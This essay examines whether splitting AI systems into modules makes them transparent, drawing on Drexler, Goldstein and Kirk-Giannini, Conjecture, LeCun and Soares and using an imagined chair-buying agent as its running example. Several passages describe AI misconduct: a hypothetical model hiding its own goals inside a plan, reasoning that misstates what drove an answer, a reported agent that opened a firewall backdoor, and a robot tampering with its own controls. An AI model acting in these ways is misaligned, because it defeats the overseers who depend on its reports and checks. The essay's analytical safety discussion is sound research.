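# Does Dividing an AI System into Modules Make It Transparent?

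## What modular AI systems are and which parts of them can be read

A modular AI system divides a task among several parts, each with a stated job, that pass data to one another. Many of the products that companies sell as "AI agents" have this form. They combine one or more large language models (programs that take in text and produce text) with search engines, databases and ordinary software. Much of the data these parts exchange is plain English that a person can read, but people disagree about whether reading it amounts to understanding the system.

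A *module*, or component, is a part of a system with a stated job and defined inputs and outputs. It may be a trained model or ordinary code. An *interface*, or boundary, is the point where one module passes data to another, together with the format of that data. The *scaffold* is the ordinary code that calls the models, routes their messages, stores memory and runs tools.

### One purchase, followed through the logs

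An imaginary company has a purchasing agent. Its scaffold joins a planner (a large language model), a supplier-search tool, a critic (a second model), a memory (a file of plain-text notes), and a payment tool.

An office manager types an instruction to buy 40 desk chairs for the Leeds office, at most £250 each, delivered by 14 March. The scaffold passes the planner this instruction along with the notes in memory, one of which records that the supplier Northgate delivered on time last autumn. The planner writes a short plan and a search query. The search tool returns three offers. Halden charges £224 a chair and Northgate £231, and both can deliver in time. The third firm would deliver too late. The planner ranks Northgate first and adds the words "good delivery record". The critic receives the instruction, the offers and the ranking, and outputs a judgement that the choice is within budget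 and on time. The scaffold then compares the total, £9,240, with a £10,000 limit set by the company's accountants, and calls the payment tool.

| Step | What a reader of the logs sees | What the reader does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The manager's sentence | What the manager would want in cases the sentence does not cover |
| Plan | The planner's text | The computation that produced this plan and not another |
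| Search | The query and the three offers | How the search tool orders its results, though its engineers may know |
| Ranking | Northgate first, with a three-word reason | Why the planner put Northgate first |
| Verdict | The critic's approval and its sentence | What in the input led the critic to approve |
| Payment | Amount, payee, time, the check against the limit | The payment tool's code, which its engineers can read |

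The log does not establish why the planner ranked Northgate above Halden, which met every condition and would have saved the company £280. The reason may have been the note about last autumn, as the planner's own words suggest. But it could also have been the order of the offers on the list, a phrase on Northgate's web page, or some association with the name left over from training, and the log could look exactly the same in each case.

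The parts of this example are common. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a language model with retrieval, tools and memory as its basic building block. It also describes a loop in which one model call writes a response and another evaluates it, and fixed checks in code between steps, like the one against the spending limit. The guide separates workflows, in which code fixes the path in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. If the purchasing system is a workflow, anyone with the code can see before the first purchase that the critic comes before the payment. But if the planner decides for itself whether to consult the critic, people can learn the order of events only from the log.

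### Code that people write and models that they train

A programmer wrote the spending check, a line of code that sends any order above £10,000 to a human. Anyone who reads the line knows what it will do with any order, including one nobody anticipated.

The planner contains no such line about suppliers. A large language model turns the incoming text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers (the *weights*) in a very long calculation, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, appends it, and runs the calculation again. An automatic procedure set the weights, starting from more or less arbitrary values and adjusting them, over an enormous number of examples, in whatever direction improved the output. If the planner has a way of trading price against reliability, it came from this procedure rather than from a designer,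 and it lies somewhere in the weights.

A company can have all of a network's weights on its own machines and still be unable to explain what they do. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher of science Creel (2020) gives the example of a network that classifies images. Someone with the weights of a small one could trace how each of its thousands of "neurons" (its simple units) responds to a new picture, layer by layer, to the final classification, but still not know why the network got the picture right or how much each neuron contributed.

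In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) review the research field that tries to find the mechanisms inside trained networks, and report that neurons and parameters often fail to map cleanly onto meaningful roles. One hypothesis is that each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. Good behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism either, since many different algorithms can solve the same task. Researchers have built tools that extract more meaningful units from a network's activity, but how coarse or fine those units are depends on the experimenter's settings, and there is no principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition. They think different ways of dividing a network may serve different purposes, such as controlling its outputs or detecting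 deception, so their argument still allows for partial knowledge.

An example that Creel discusses illustrates partial knowledge of a network. Google researchers worked backwards from a network's labels to pictures of what it had learned to look for. Its pictures of dumbbells included arms, and the team concluded that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without somebody holding it. They probably could not have discovered this from the network's outputs alone. But it is still hard to say which group of neurons to alter to remove the arms, and the usual remedy is to retrain the network with better photographs.

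An *opaque component* is a trained model whose outputs people can observe but whose internal computation nobody can yet explain well enough to predict it in new situations. The planner and the critic are opaque components. The scaffold, the spending check and the payment tool are not, at least as long as somebody maintains their code.

### Transparency of the algorithm, of the code and of the run

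Scientists who depend on software they cannot fully follow, such as climate models, faced this problem before language models existed. Creel's paper, which is mainly about these scientists, divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular execution, including the hardware and data. Creel argues against earlier philosophers that a person can have any one of these without the others.

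Functional transparency looks easy at the level of the whole purchasing agent, because its rule is to plan, search, rank, check and pay. But nobody has the algorithm for the ranking step. Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Engineers know in detail the algorithm that guides the planner's learning, but they don't have the one it learned.

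They can approximate it locally. A technique called LIME probes an opaque classifier from outside and fits a simple model to its outputs near one case. For a medical system, the result might be a short list of the symptoms that counted towards a diagnosis of flu. The company could do something similar by changing Northgate's price, delivery date or place on the list and seeing when the ranking changes. This would give the company some functional transparency about this one purchase, but it would not reveal the planner's procedure. In the medical example, LIME describes only the pattern of the system's outputs, and the system never builds the short list that LIME reports.

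Structural transparency requires understanding how the code as written brings about the result, not just having access to it. A competent programmer can understand a scaffold of a few hundred lines in this way, but ready-made frameworks can make it harder. Anthropic warns that these frameworks, which many developers use, can hide the underlying prompts and responses, and that wrong assumptions about their inner workings are a common source of error. The program that performs the planner's arithmetic may also be short and clear, but it is the same whichever supplier the planner prefers. The differences lie in the weights, and a map of billions of tiny units and their connections explains very little.

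The logs are most useful for run transparency. Some faults are invisible in both the algorithm and the code. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, and scores for the risk of reoffending that are racially biased because the arrest records behind them are. A similar fault in the purchasing agent might be an out-of-date price returned by the search tool. Even a perfect understanding of the planner would not reveal that error, but a clerk could find it in minutes by comparing the log with Halden's current price list. A full record would also need the version of each model and the exact text each one received, including the notes from memory.

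*Boundary transparency* is the ability to read everything that passes between modules, but not what happens inside them. It provides much of what run transparency requires.

### Why people divide systems into modules

The idea that dividing complicated things makes them understandable is much older than language models. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked what justifies a scientist in treating a very complex part as elementary, as an astronomer may treat a star. His answer was near-decomposability, which means that each part of a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

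His illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* at a rate *r<sub>ij</sub>* per degree of difference between them. This rate is large within a room, small (below some bound ε) across a wall between rooms, and zero between cubicles that share no wall. Fewer systems qualify if ε must be smaller. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in each room even out within hours, while the rooms take days to converge. After those first hours, one thermometer per room describes the whole building well enough.

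A modular AI system resembles this building in one respect. The planner performs an immense amount of computation for every word but passes only a few hundred words to the critic. But modules can be strongly connected even through a narrow channel. Only an average passes between Simon's rooms, and the detail of any one cubicle hardly affects it, whereas a single word from the critic can stop a £9,240 payment. The memory file also makes this month's ranking depend on a note from last autumn. So the box diagram alone does not show that an AI system is nearly decomposable. Simon made a similar remark about human organisations, where the formal hierarchy exists only on paper and the real one has many other connections.

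Software engineers had a more practical reason to divide systems into modules, which was to make them easier to understand and change. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, treated a module as an assignment of responsibility and compared two designs for a small program that makes an alphabetical index. In the first design, each processing step had its own module, as in a flowchart. In the second, each module hid one design decision from all the others, and its interface revealed as little as possible about its inner workings. Changing how the program packs characters in memory would mean altering every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas also thought, though he called this judgement subjective, that a reader could understand the first design only as a whole but could study the second one module at a time. The two designs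 might even produce identical running programs and differ only in the descriptions that people use to understand and change them.

This principle, information hiding, means that the users of a module don't need to look inside it, and it works because someone else can. The purchasing agent's scaffold calls the payment tool without any knowledge of banking protocols, and if a payment goes astray, an engineer at the payment firm reads the code and finds the fault. The planner's way of ranking suppliers is also hidden from the rest of the system, but no engineer knows what it is. Parnas assumed that every interface hid a decision that some programmer had made and could explain. The modules in his conventional design were "small enough and simple enough to be thoroughly understood", which is not true of a large language model.

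### Different questions under one word

"Is it transparent?" is therefore more than one question. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers on AI apply the word to different objects, and sometimes mean a property of the system and sometimes the situation of the people who face it. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, object to equating seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

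It helps to separate three questions about the purchasing agent. The first is what the system did. Good logs show that it bought 40 chairs from Northgate for £9,240 after an approval from the critic. The second is how a component computed its output. The payment tool's code contains the answer for that tool, but nobody has a full answer for the planner's ranking. The third is what the system is aiming at.

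In that last question, a *goal* is whatever in a system consistently selects among its options, including in situations nobody has yet observed. The manager's written instruction is a goal only if it guides the system's choices in this way. Suppose one planner looks for reliable suppliers that meet the stated conditions, and another favours any supplier named in memory. As long as every remembered supplier is reliable and within budget, the two may make the same purchases and give the same reasons. Their choices diverge once memory includes a supplier that is unreliable or over budget. How far boundary records can distinguish such goals is a separate and difficult question.

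Some authors, including the engineer Eric Drexler, believe that dividing a system into separate models that exchange written proposals and criticisms lets people inspect its goals and plans. Others answer that each capable component is still opaque inside. A third group thinks that checks on what goes into and out of each component can make that opacity harmless for some purposes, even if nobody learns why a component preferred one plan to another.

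## The case that a modular design makes goals and plans readable

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes two pictures of a highly capable AI system. In the older one, a single powerful agent both plans and acts. Its goals and plans are internal and may be unreadable, and it may be deceiving the people who try to control it. Drexler thinks language models have made this design optional. A language model produces many different outputs in response to a prompt, most of which people discard, and he doesn't regard the model itself as an agent pursuing goals.

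His alternative is the *open agency*. A person states a goal in a prompt, and several models write different plans for reaching it. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. Other models monitor the results and help revise the next steps.

The goal is therefore in the prompt, and the plan is in the documents that pass from one model to another. Drexler also expects such a system to accept correction, because a planning model takes whatever goal the next prompt contains, while an agent with goals of its own may defend them against change.

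He expects the plans to be readable because the components that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it, so it can't remain a pattern of numbers inside the planner. He adds, with caveats, that humans may be able to interpret it too, and that critics can reject a badly explained plan. This argument is stronger for actions than for reasons. In the chair purchase, the planner has to give the payment tool a payee and an amount. But the tool doesn't need the planner's reason for choosing Northgate, and it would work equally well if the stated reason were false.

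Drexler had already argued against the single-agent picture in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which described advanced AI as a collection of services for particular tasks. An open agency is an arrangement of roles, and its components need not be narrow or weak. In principle, very capable models, or even one such model, could fill all the roles. His follow-up essay, *Role Architectures* (2023), addresses why anyone would divide a task that one model could do alone. Drexler argues that the same model can help to design the roles and then fill them. An extra role may require only another prompt, and an extra cross-check uses computer time, whereas a human organisation would pay a salary.

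The arrangement is supposed to be safe for two reasons. First, no single proposal, judgement or action carries very high stakes, so the system can tolerate models that only usually do roughly what people want. Second, each call to a model is a separate episode that begins with the same fixed weights and no memory of earlier calls. A persistent memory breaks this separation, but Drexler accepts that some tasks need one. He wants it to consist of interpretable descriptions, so that people can audit where the information came from and what used it. He concedes that this may be hard to achieve without losing capability.

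He has in mind large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already involve many specialists over a long time. He thinks a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving a car or playing a board game.

### Beliefs and desires in a text file

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make a bolder claim for a simpler design. Their *language agent* has one large language model at its core and one or more files that list its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. A program called the scaffold determines how the model processes each entry. A sentence counts as one of the agent's desires because the scaffold gives it to the model as something to plan for.

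Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that gives an occupation, relationships and goals. The program records what the resident observes, also in plain language, in a "memory stream". The stream soon becomes too long to use in full, so the language model (GPT-3.5) scores memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. The program also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from them, such as what the resident values or who their friends are, and stores these too. The model uses all this to write a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election. He spends the day asking for votes, and by the evening the whole town is talking about his chances.

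Anyone can open the file to see what Sam is trying to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this helps with three problems that make it hard to align AI systems with their designers' intentions.

Reward misspecification occurs when the score used in training doesn't capture what the designer wants. Popov and colleagues tried to train a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. Nobody has to design such a score for a language agent. The user writes "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the language model interprets the request with enough common sense to rule out flipping the brick.

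Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is specified correctly, because the system may learn a different goal that earned the same rewards in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. In a new environment with few chests and many keys, the agents turned out to have learned to collect keys as well as open chests. The researchers also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it tended to choose the gem. Its training had never separated colour from shape, but a user can tell a language agent which of them matters.

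These two answers are good ones for the agent's task. But the language model that interprets the sentence was also trained, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples include language models. They report that models trained on human approval tend to give answers that match what users probably think. They also cite InstructGPT, which was meant to give helpful answers to harmless questions but explained how to steal without getting caught. Writing down a goal spares the user from designing a reward, but it can't undo any effects that earlier rewards had on the language model.

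To address the third problem, uninterpretability, they borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind. People explain one another at the personal level, by beliefs and desires, and rarely know anything about the subpersonal level, the neurons. A language agent's file is at the personal level, and the network that turns the file into a plan is at the subpersonal level. They accept that their proposal may contribute little to understanding the network, but they think it lets people "skirt these issues" and still explain the agent's behaviour. They also expect, but don't test, that if someone asked GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, its answers would reliably match how it would change the plan in other circumstances.

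### What the readable file is supposed to do for the risk

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then estimate how much language agents should reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. They start from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the catastrophe into steps. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened and that someone has built artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities.

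| Step | Starting estimate | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
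| All four (the product) | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

They say that a rational estimate should fall by about a factor of ten. It falls by a factor of about 200 in one of their two worked examples and about 5 in the other. They find precise probabilities hard to assign and offer the figures only as illustrations. The reductions are assumptions, so the arithmetic shows how much follows from their judgement about language agents but adds no evidence for it. That judgement includes a forecast that developers will adopt these agents because they are capable, easy to use and easy to understand.

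The table does show how much depends on reading the file. They lowered the figure in the third row because people, or AI systems weaker than the agent, could read its plans and disable it if it was preparing to seek power. If the file were useless for this purpose and the rest of their argument held, that figure would return to 0.4, and the totals would rise to about 0.5% and 3.7%.

They also consider a future language model, "GPT-10", that has developed goals of its own. If asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think the architecture makes this difficult. The model isn't told that its outputs drive an agent or how the agent works, so it has no incentive to mislead and wouldn't know how to steer the agent. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could keep a long-term plan only in the agent's memory, where people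 could read it.

I would not put much weight on the ignorance of the model, because it depends on a feature that many agents lack.

When a model chooses its own tool calls, as in the agents that Anthropic's guide describes, the scaffold has to give the model a list of its tools. The argument about memory is better, but it covers only schemes that need information carried from one call to the next. If training left a preference for Northgate in the planner's weights, that preference would affect every call without leaving anything in the file.

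Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also propose two fallback measures. Developers could improve an agent's memory and tools while keeping its language model no more capable than GPT-4, and they could have GPT-4 rate how dangerous each plan is before the agent acts on it.

### Small modules that reason in human steps

Drexler allows very capable models in every role, whereas the London company Conjecture wanted to restrict the components themselves. Its February 2023 proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most of modern machine learning. Conjecture wanted to build systems with as little Magic as possible and keep a record of where it is. The company compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers must use the word "unsafe" to mark any code that gives up the usual guarantees about memory.

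The systems would copy the logical steps of human reasoning without simulating neurons. Conjecture wanted a program that was good at chess for the same reasons that humans are. A test of success was whether the systems could replace the people in an organisation without drastically changing how it behaves. Conjecture hoped the systems would then stay within human levels of ability, where laws and institutions already work tolerably well, and would fail in familiar ways.

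Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a design in which engineers would train models for specific, predictable tasks, use large language models sparingly, and join the parts with ordinary software under human supervision. They would avoid autonomous agents. They would also avoid adjusting all the modules together based on the final result (end-to-end training), because the system's goals would then come from a process that nobody understands.

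In this version, the goal comes from the human user. Conjecture expected that engineers could largely separate human-like reasoning from human emotions and desires, and so build a system that a careful user could assign one task after another. A malicious user could also assign it tasks, and Conjecture acknowledged that its proposal would exchange the risk of misaligned AI for the risk of misuse.

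It is hard to judge whether any of this would have worked. Conjecture withheld most technical details because it believed that other companies were racing towards more powerful AI. Readers complained that the proposal listed desirable properties without a method for achieving them, and asked how it could compete. Conjecture itself expected its path to be slower, and compared the situation to chess, where the self-taught AlphaZero far surpassed the laboriously hand-built Deep Blue. The company's page on the subject now links to a December 2024 roadmap for what it calls "Cognitive Software".

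### An objective in a module of its own

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, proposes a quite different architecture. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes its six modules, and slides by LeCun (2023) summarise them. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module computes the cost, or "discomfort", of those states, and the actor looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. A short-term memory records states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules, including the cost module, for each task.

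In LeCun's design, the goal is in the cost module, and it is tied to behaviour much more closely than a prompt is. A language model may not follow a sentence in its prompt, but LeCun's actor plans by minimising whatever the cost module computes. This goal may be much harder to read than a prompt, though. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, which means that it can calculate how a small change in its input would affect an objective and pass that information back to the modules before it. This suits modules that exchange numbers, so someone inspecting what passes between them might find nothing like an English sentence.

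LeCun has also claimed that such systems would be controllable, and even kind and empathetic. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He thinks the architecture might produce such systems, but only if somebody solves a hard problem about the intrinsic cost, a part of the cost module that works loosely like innate human drives such as pain.

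A robot's designers could write a rule that makes a low battery uncomfortable, but nobody knows how to write a rule that makes every form of unkindness uncomfortable. If the designers trained a network to recognise unkindness instead, the module labelled "cost" would contain another opaque component. They would know from the label which module held the objective, but not what the objective was.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, suggests adding an "Altruism Controller" that would reconfigure the actor to produce more considerate plans when a plan unexpectedly turned out badly for others. The reply acknowledges that this is no ironclad guarantee, since the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it. It also points out that a robot able to tamper with itself could alter the supposedly unchangeable intrinsic cost. The proposal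 gives the system a way to learn from failures that it notices, but the controller still needs to recognise what counts as considerate.

### Agency from scaffolding and agency from training

Readable text matters less if a system's aims come from somewhere other than that text. In *On the future of language models* (2023), Owen Cotton-Barratt describes three ways a system made of language models could come to behave like an agent. The model might imitate a person or character from its training text, which he considers mostly a side issue. Programmers might write scaffold code that gives the model an explicit goal, asks it for a plan, and turns the answer into further prompts. Or the agency might come from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to do better on some measure. Because pursuing goals is useful for many tasks, selecting for good performance may also select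 for agency.

He is much more comfortable with agency that comes from scaffolding than with agency that comes from fine-tuning. People can read the thoughts a scaffolded system writes down and change its goals by editing them. They still can't read the process that produces each thought, but he suggests this process may be much less like an agent. With fine-tuning, he expects that by default people won't really understand the goals that emerge.

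He worries about a mixture, because a model whose own agency came from training might have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts in the text the scaffold makes it write. He therefore recommends fine-tuning models for local virtues such as honest and helpful answers, but not for overall success at getting things done in the world. He would also be wary of intensive automatic searches for the best scaffold, because a scaffold selected for one fixed task may pursue that task in ways its messages don't explicitly state.

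This advice goes against what he expects developers to do. Elsewhere in the same essay, he calls it implausible that the best systems will do without fine-tuning. Developers would then have to deliberately preserve the case in which all the agency comes from the scaffold, and they would probably have to give something up to do so.

Cotton-Barratt also discusses Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken systems with researchers' own knowledge built in. Such methods might overtake hand-written scaffolds too. Developers might train the whole system end to end, and the modules might replace English with some more efficient code. He takes this seriously but doesn't think it is decisive. Developers could limit their search to readable scaffolds, which language models could propose in large numbers, and maintain translation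 tools if the messages stopped being in English. For systems whose thoughts no human could follow, he imagines a chain of auditors, each slightly less powerful than the system it audits, ending with one that people can understand.

Drexler answers differently in *Role Architectures*. He thinks the bitter lesson is about how to build learning systems and has little bearing on how to apply them. One general model can do many jobs, but it still needs a different prompt for each, and a complicated project will still have a complicated workflow. This is a good reason to expect roles to survive, but a weaker reason to expect the messages between them to remain readable.

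Zhang (2026) predicts in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* that the language models people use in the near future will be what they now call scaffolds. He recalls that for much of this decade, many people thought scaling would make any work other than improving the base model obsolete. If his prediction is right, scaffolds will remain in use. Whether they stay readable depends on how developers optimise them, which is where Cotton-Barratt's warning applies.

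### The argument in premises

The versions built on language share an argument, which can be set out as follows.

1. People can divide a demanding task among modules that pass readable messages to one another.
2. The system's stated goal has a known place, such as a prompt, a memory file or a user's instruction.
3. The stated goal governs what the system does, including in situations that nobody has tested. *(Disputed)*
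4. The messages are faithful, which means that they match what actually produced the behaviour. *(Disputed)*
5. Each component is easier to vouch for than a single system that does the whole task. *(Disputed)*
6. So people who read the goal and the messages can learn what the system is aiming at and how it plans to get there, in time to correct or stop it.

LeCun's architecture only partly supports this case. It keeps the objective in a known place and plans according to it, but it doesn't require the objective to be in a form that people can read.

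**The stated goal governs behaviour.** Ordinary use supports this to some extent, since the purchasing agent looks for desks when the office manager asks for them. But this shows only that the instruction has a strong influence, and the agent could have other preferences too. Drexler himself notes that training on human feedback could give a model strong and perhaps perverse preferences of its own. *Goals Without Authors*, from the research organisation LawZero, describes models that act as though they had such goals. Its opening example comes from a December 2025 preprint by Alibaba researchers, who found that one of their agents had connected to an outside address and in effect opened a backdoor in the company's firewall. An incident like this can't alone show what the agent was aiming at. Tests that vary the written goal and the situation are more informative.

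**The messages are faithful.** *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, August 2025) restates the open-agency idea and compares such a system to a corporation. A corporation is more open than a single human brain because its employees write memos about their plans and reasons, and other people can read them. But the comparison supports transparency only if the memos reflect what drives the corporation. If the true strategy is in the chief executive's head, an inspector could read every memo and miss it.

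He has also argued that, to the extent that a prompt really structures what an agent is trying to do, people who can read and edit the prompt can inspect and change the agent's motivations. This is the most attractive feature of the approach, because nobody can yet do the same with a network's weights. But the extent to which prompts do structure an agent's goals is disputed, and being able to read a prompt doesn't show that it does.

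Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss one piece of evidence against faithfulness. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that language models sometimes wrote out reasoning for an answer suggested by a hint in the prompt, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply seems too quick, because an agent that reads web pages and its own old notes takes in text that nobody has checked for bias, such as a supplier's description of itself as the obvious choice.

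**Each component is easier to trust.** Conjecture would make the components simple enough to understand, while Drexler would limit the damage any one of them could do. Carlsmith suggests a corporation staffed entirely by copies of GPT-4 that write text people can read. Its owners might be fairly confident that none of the copies was plotting against them, because the model isn't capable enough. This is a reasonable argument for weak components, but it doesn't apply to the arbitrarily capable models that Drexler permits. Carlsmith also doubts that open agency will be both feasible and competitive for the most advanced systems.

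Vouching for each component may also not be enough. A reader of Drexler's essay objected that even if every agent in an open agency were mostly aligned, the system could still be under strong pressure in a bad direction, such as towards a larger budget. In the purchasing company, each planner might honestly describe its project as worthwhile, and the critics might honestly prefer the more ambitious proposals. Spending would then rise each year even though no document stated this as a goal.

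## The case that the opacity only moves into the components

Readable messages between components make a system easier to trust only if the components themselves are easier to trust than a single system that does the whole job. In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued that no system powerful enough to matter meets this condition. He was replying to Drexler's earlier proposal to split AI into separate services, none of which would pursue goals of its own. Soares attributed the proposal to an "Imaginary Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

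He replies that, for any task that demands broad and flexible intelligence, either the separate services lack what makes intelligence powerful and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend).

1. Either no component of the system has the general ability that the task demands, or at least one component has it.
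2. If no component has it, the system can't do the task.
3. If a component has it, aligning that component is as hard as aligning a single system that does everything.
4. So a modular system either can't do the task or leaves the alignment problem as hard as it was.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is true of any system. Premises 2 and 3 are open to dispute.

Soares believes premise 3 because of what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will spread quickly to many new fields, while the good behaviour it learned in training will not. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who invented birth control. He thinks tools for reading a system's thoughts may fail at the same moment. Someone who had learned to decode the visual cortex of early mammals would not be able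 to follow a descendant of those mammals reasoning about topology. If the turn happens inside one component, readable messages between the components won't prevent it.

### Whether weak parts can make a strong whole

Premise 2 is false as a general rule. A payroll program consists of instructions that each do almost nothing, and a shipyard builds ships that no employee could design alone. Soares observes that people owe many of their modern abilities to culture and textbooks rather than to their genes, so written records can add a great deal to what people can do. But everyone who wrote a textbook already had general intelligence, so the example shows that a good arrangement can add to the ability of capable parts, not that it can make up for parts that lack ability.

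Developers also need a way to arrange the simple parts. People can divide payroll into trivial steps because they understand payroll completely, but nobody understands scientific research that well. A developer could find an arrangement for research through the kind of automatic search that worries Cotton-Barratt. But then people might not know why the arrangement worked, and the opacity would have moved into the connections between the parts.

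Soares was thinking of a far larger task than payroll. He doubts that people with narrow AI services could perform a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to end the period in which somebody's AI might destroy the world. This is mainly because he expects undivided systems to snowball in ability and cause the catastrophe before anyone could use the divided ones to prevent it. Drexler answers that systems with bounded tasks could still be excellent at engineering and planning, and could help people build defences first. This dispute has little to do with opacity, because a divided system could be perfectly readable and still come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

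### Whether a strong part is as hard to align as a strong whole

Drexler doesn't try to escape the dilemma by keeping the parts weak. In his essay on open agencies, he warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". When Soares's dilemma came up in an online discussion, Drexler replied that it confused the services model with his separate argument that AI systems need not conspire, an argument that assumes no limit on their intelligence. So he must reject premise 3. The researcher known as davidad, who also rejects it, accepts that one component may hold the general ability but would check its designs against a formal specification.

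In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler argues that a capable model need not have aims of its own. Evolution removes the organisms that fail, whereas training adjusts a model gradually, and developers copy useful ideas from one another's systems. He thinks these different pressures produce different defaults. Current systems have what he calls "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence to a task when somebody prompts them or gives them a role.

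If he is right, a strong planner is less dangerous than a strong independent agent. But his argument is about defaults, which intensive training for success at long tasks might override, as Cotton-Barratt feared. The planner would also still be opaque, because even a planner without goals of its own weighs price against reliability in a way nobody can read.

### The test of the less clever homunculus

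Philosophers of mind have a test for whether dividing a system into parts explains it. Suppose a theory of vision has pictures arriving in the brain, where a little man (a *homunculus*) looks at them. The theory doesn't explain vision, because it leaves unexplained how the little man sees. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes his answer from *Brainstorms*, a book he published thirty years earlier. An AI programmer may start with a committee of little men, such as evaluators, rememberers and overseers, but must then divide each of them into "less clever homunculi", and go on until the remaining jobs are as simple as picking the larger of two numbers. A machine can do that, so no little man is left to explain. The philosopher William Lycan defended a general theory of mind based on the same idea.

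Nizami, in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, denies that Dennett can reduce the homunculus, and complains that neuroscientists take the homunculus's place when they study the brain's signals. But the test is useful for AI systems whether or not it solves the problem of the mind. Dividing a system reduces its opacity if each part is simpler to understand than the whole, but not if one part, such as a "planner", is as clever as the whole, because that part is another homunculus.

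A less capable part isn't always easier to understand. The small image classifier in Creel's paper can do only one thing, yet nobody can say why it classifies a picture correctly. Dennett's series ends in adders and subtractors, which people understand completely, while the division of an AI system into modules usually stops much earlier, at trained models. A weak model may be easier to vouch for because it can do less harm, but that doesn't make its workings easier to understand.

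Simple parts aren't enough to make a system transparent either. A large language model consists of additions and multiplications, each as simple as Dennett's account requires, yet it is still opaque. The middle of Dennett's flow chart contains jobs that are smaller than the whole task but larger than a single sum. A person can describe these jobs, and together they explain the level above. No equivalent is known in a large language model. Modular design is an attempt to supply these intermediate jobs.

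A system made of safe parts may also be unsafe as a whole, as with the honest planners and critics whose spending rose every year. An inspector could find every short step in a chain of reasoning harmless and still miss an aim that is apparent only from the whole chain.

### The same chairs with two different planners

Suppose the purchasing company replaces its planner with fifty simple steps. One step discards any offer that would arrive after 14 March. Another multiplies price by quantity, which gives £8,960 for Halden and £9,240 for Northgate. To allow for risk, a later step adds 5% to the total for any supplier that has never delivered to the company. Halden is new, so its total rises to £9,408 and Northgate comes first.

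The company can now see that Northgate won because of the 5% allowance, which it couldn't tell from the original log. A clerk can also work out that Halden would have won at any price below £220 a chair. A few steps may still use a small trained model, for instance to find the delivery date in a supplier's email. Nobody can fully explain that model, but its only output is a date, and the company can test it on thousands of old emails.

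This planner does well on Dennett's test, but it can't do much. If Halden offers refurbished chairs at £90, or a discount to customers who also buy desks, none of the fifty steps applies. The company can write a new step for each case, or it can add a single step called "deal with anything unusual" and give it to a frontier model, one of the most capable general models available. The diagram would then show fifty-one modules, and one of them would make nearly all the decisions that anyone might want explained.

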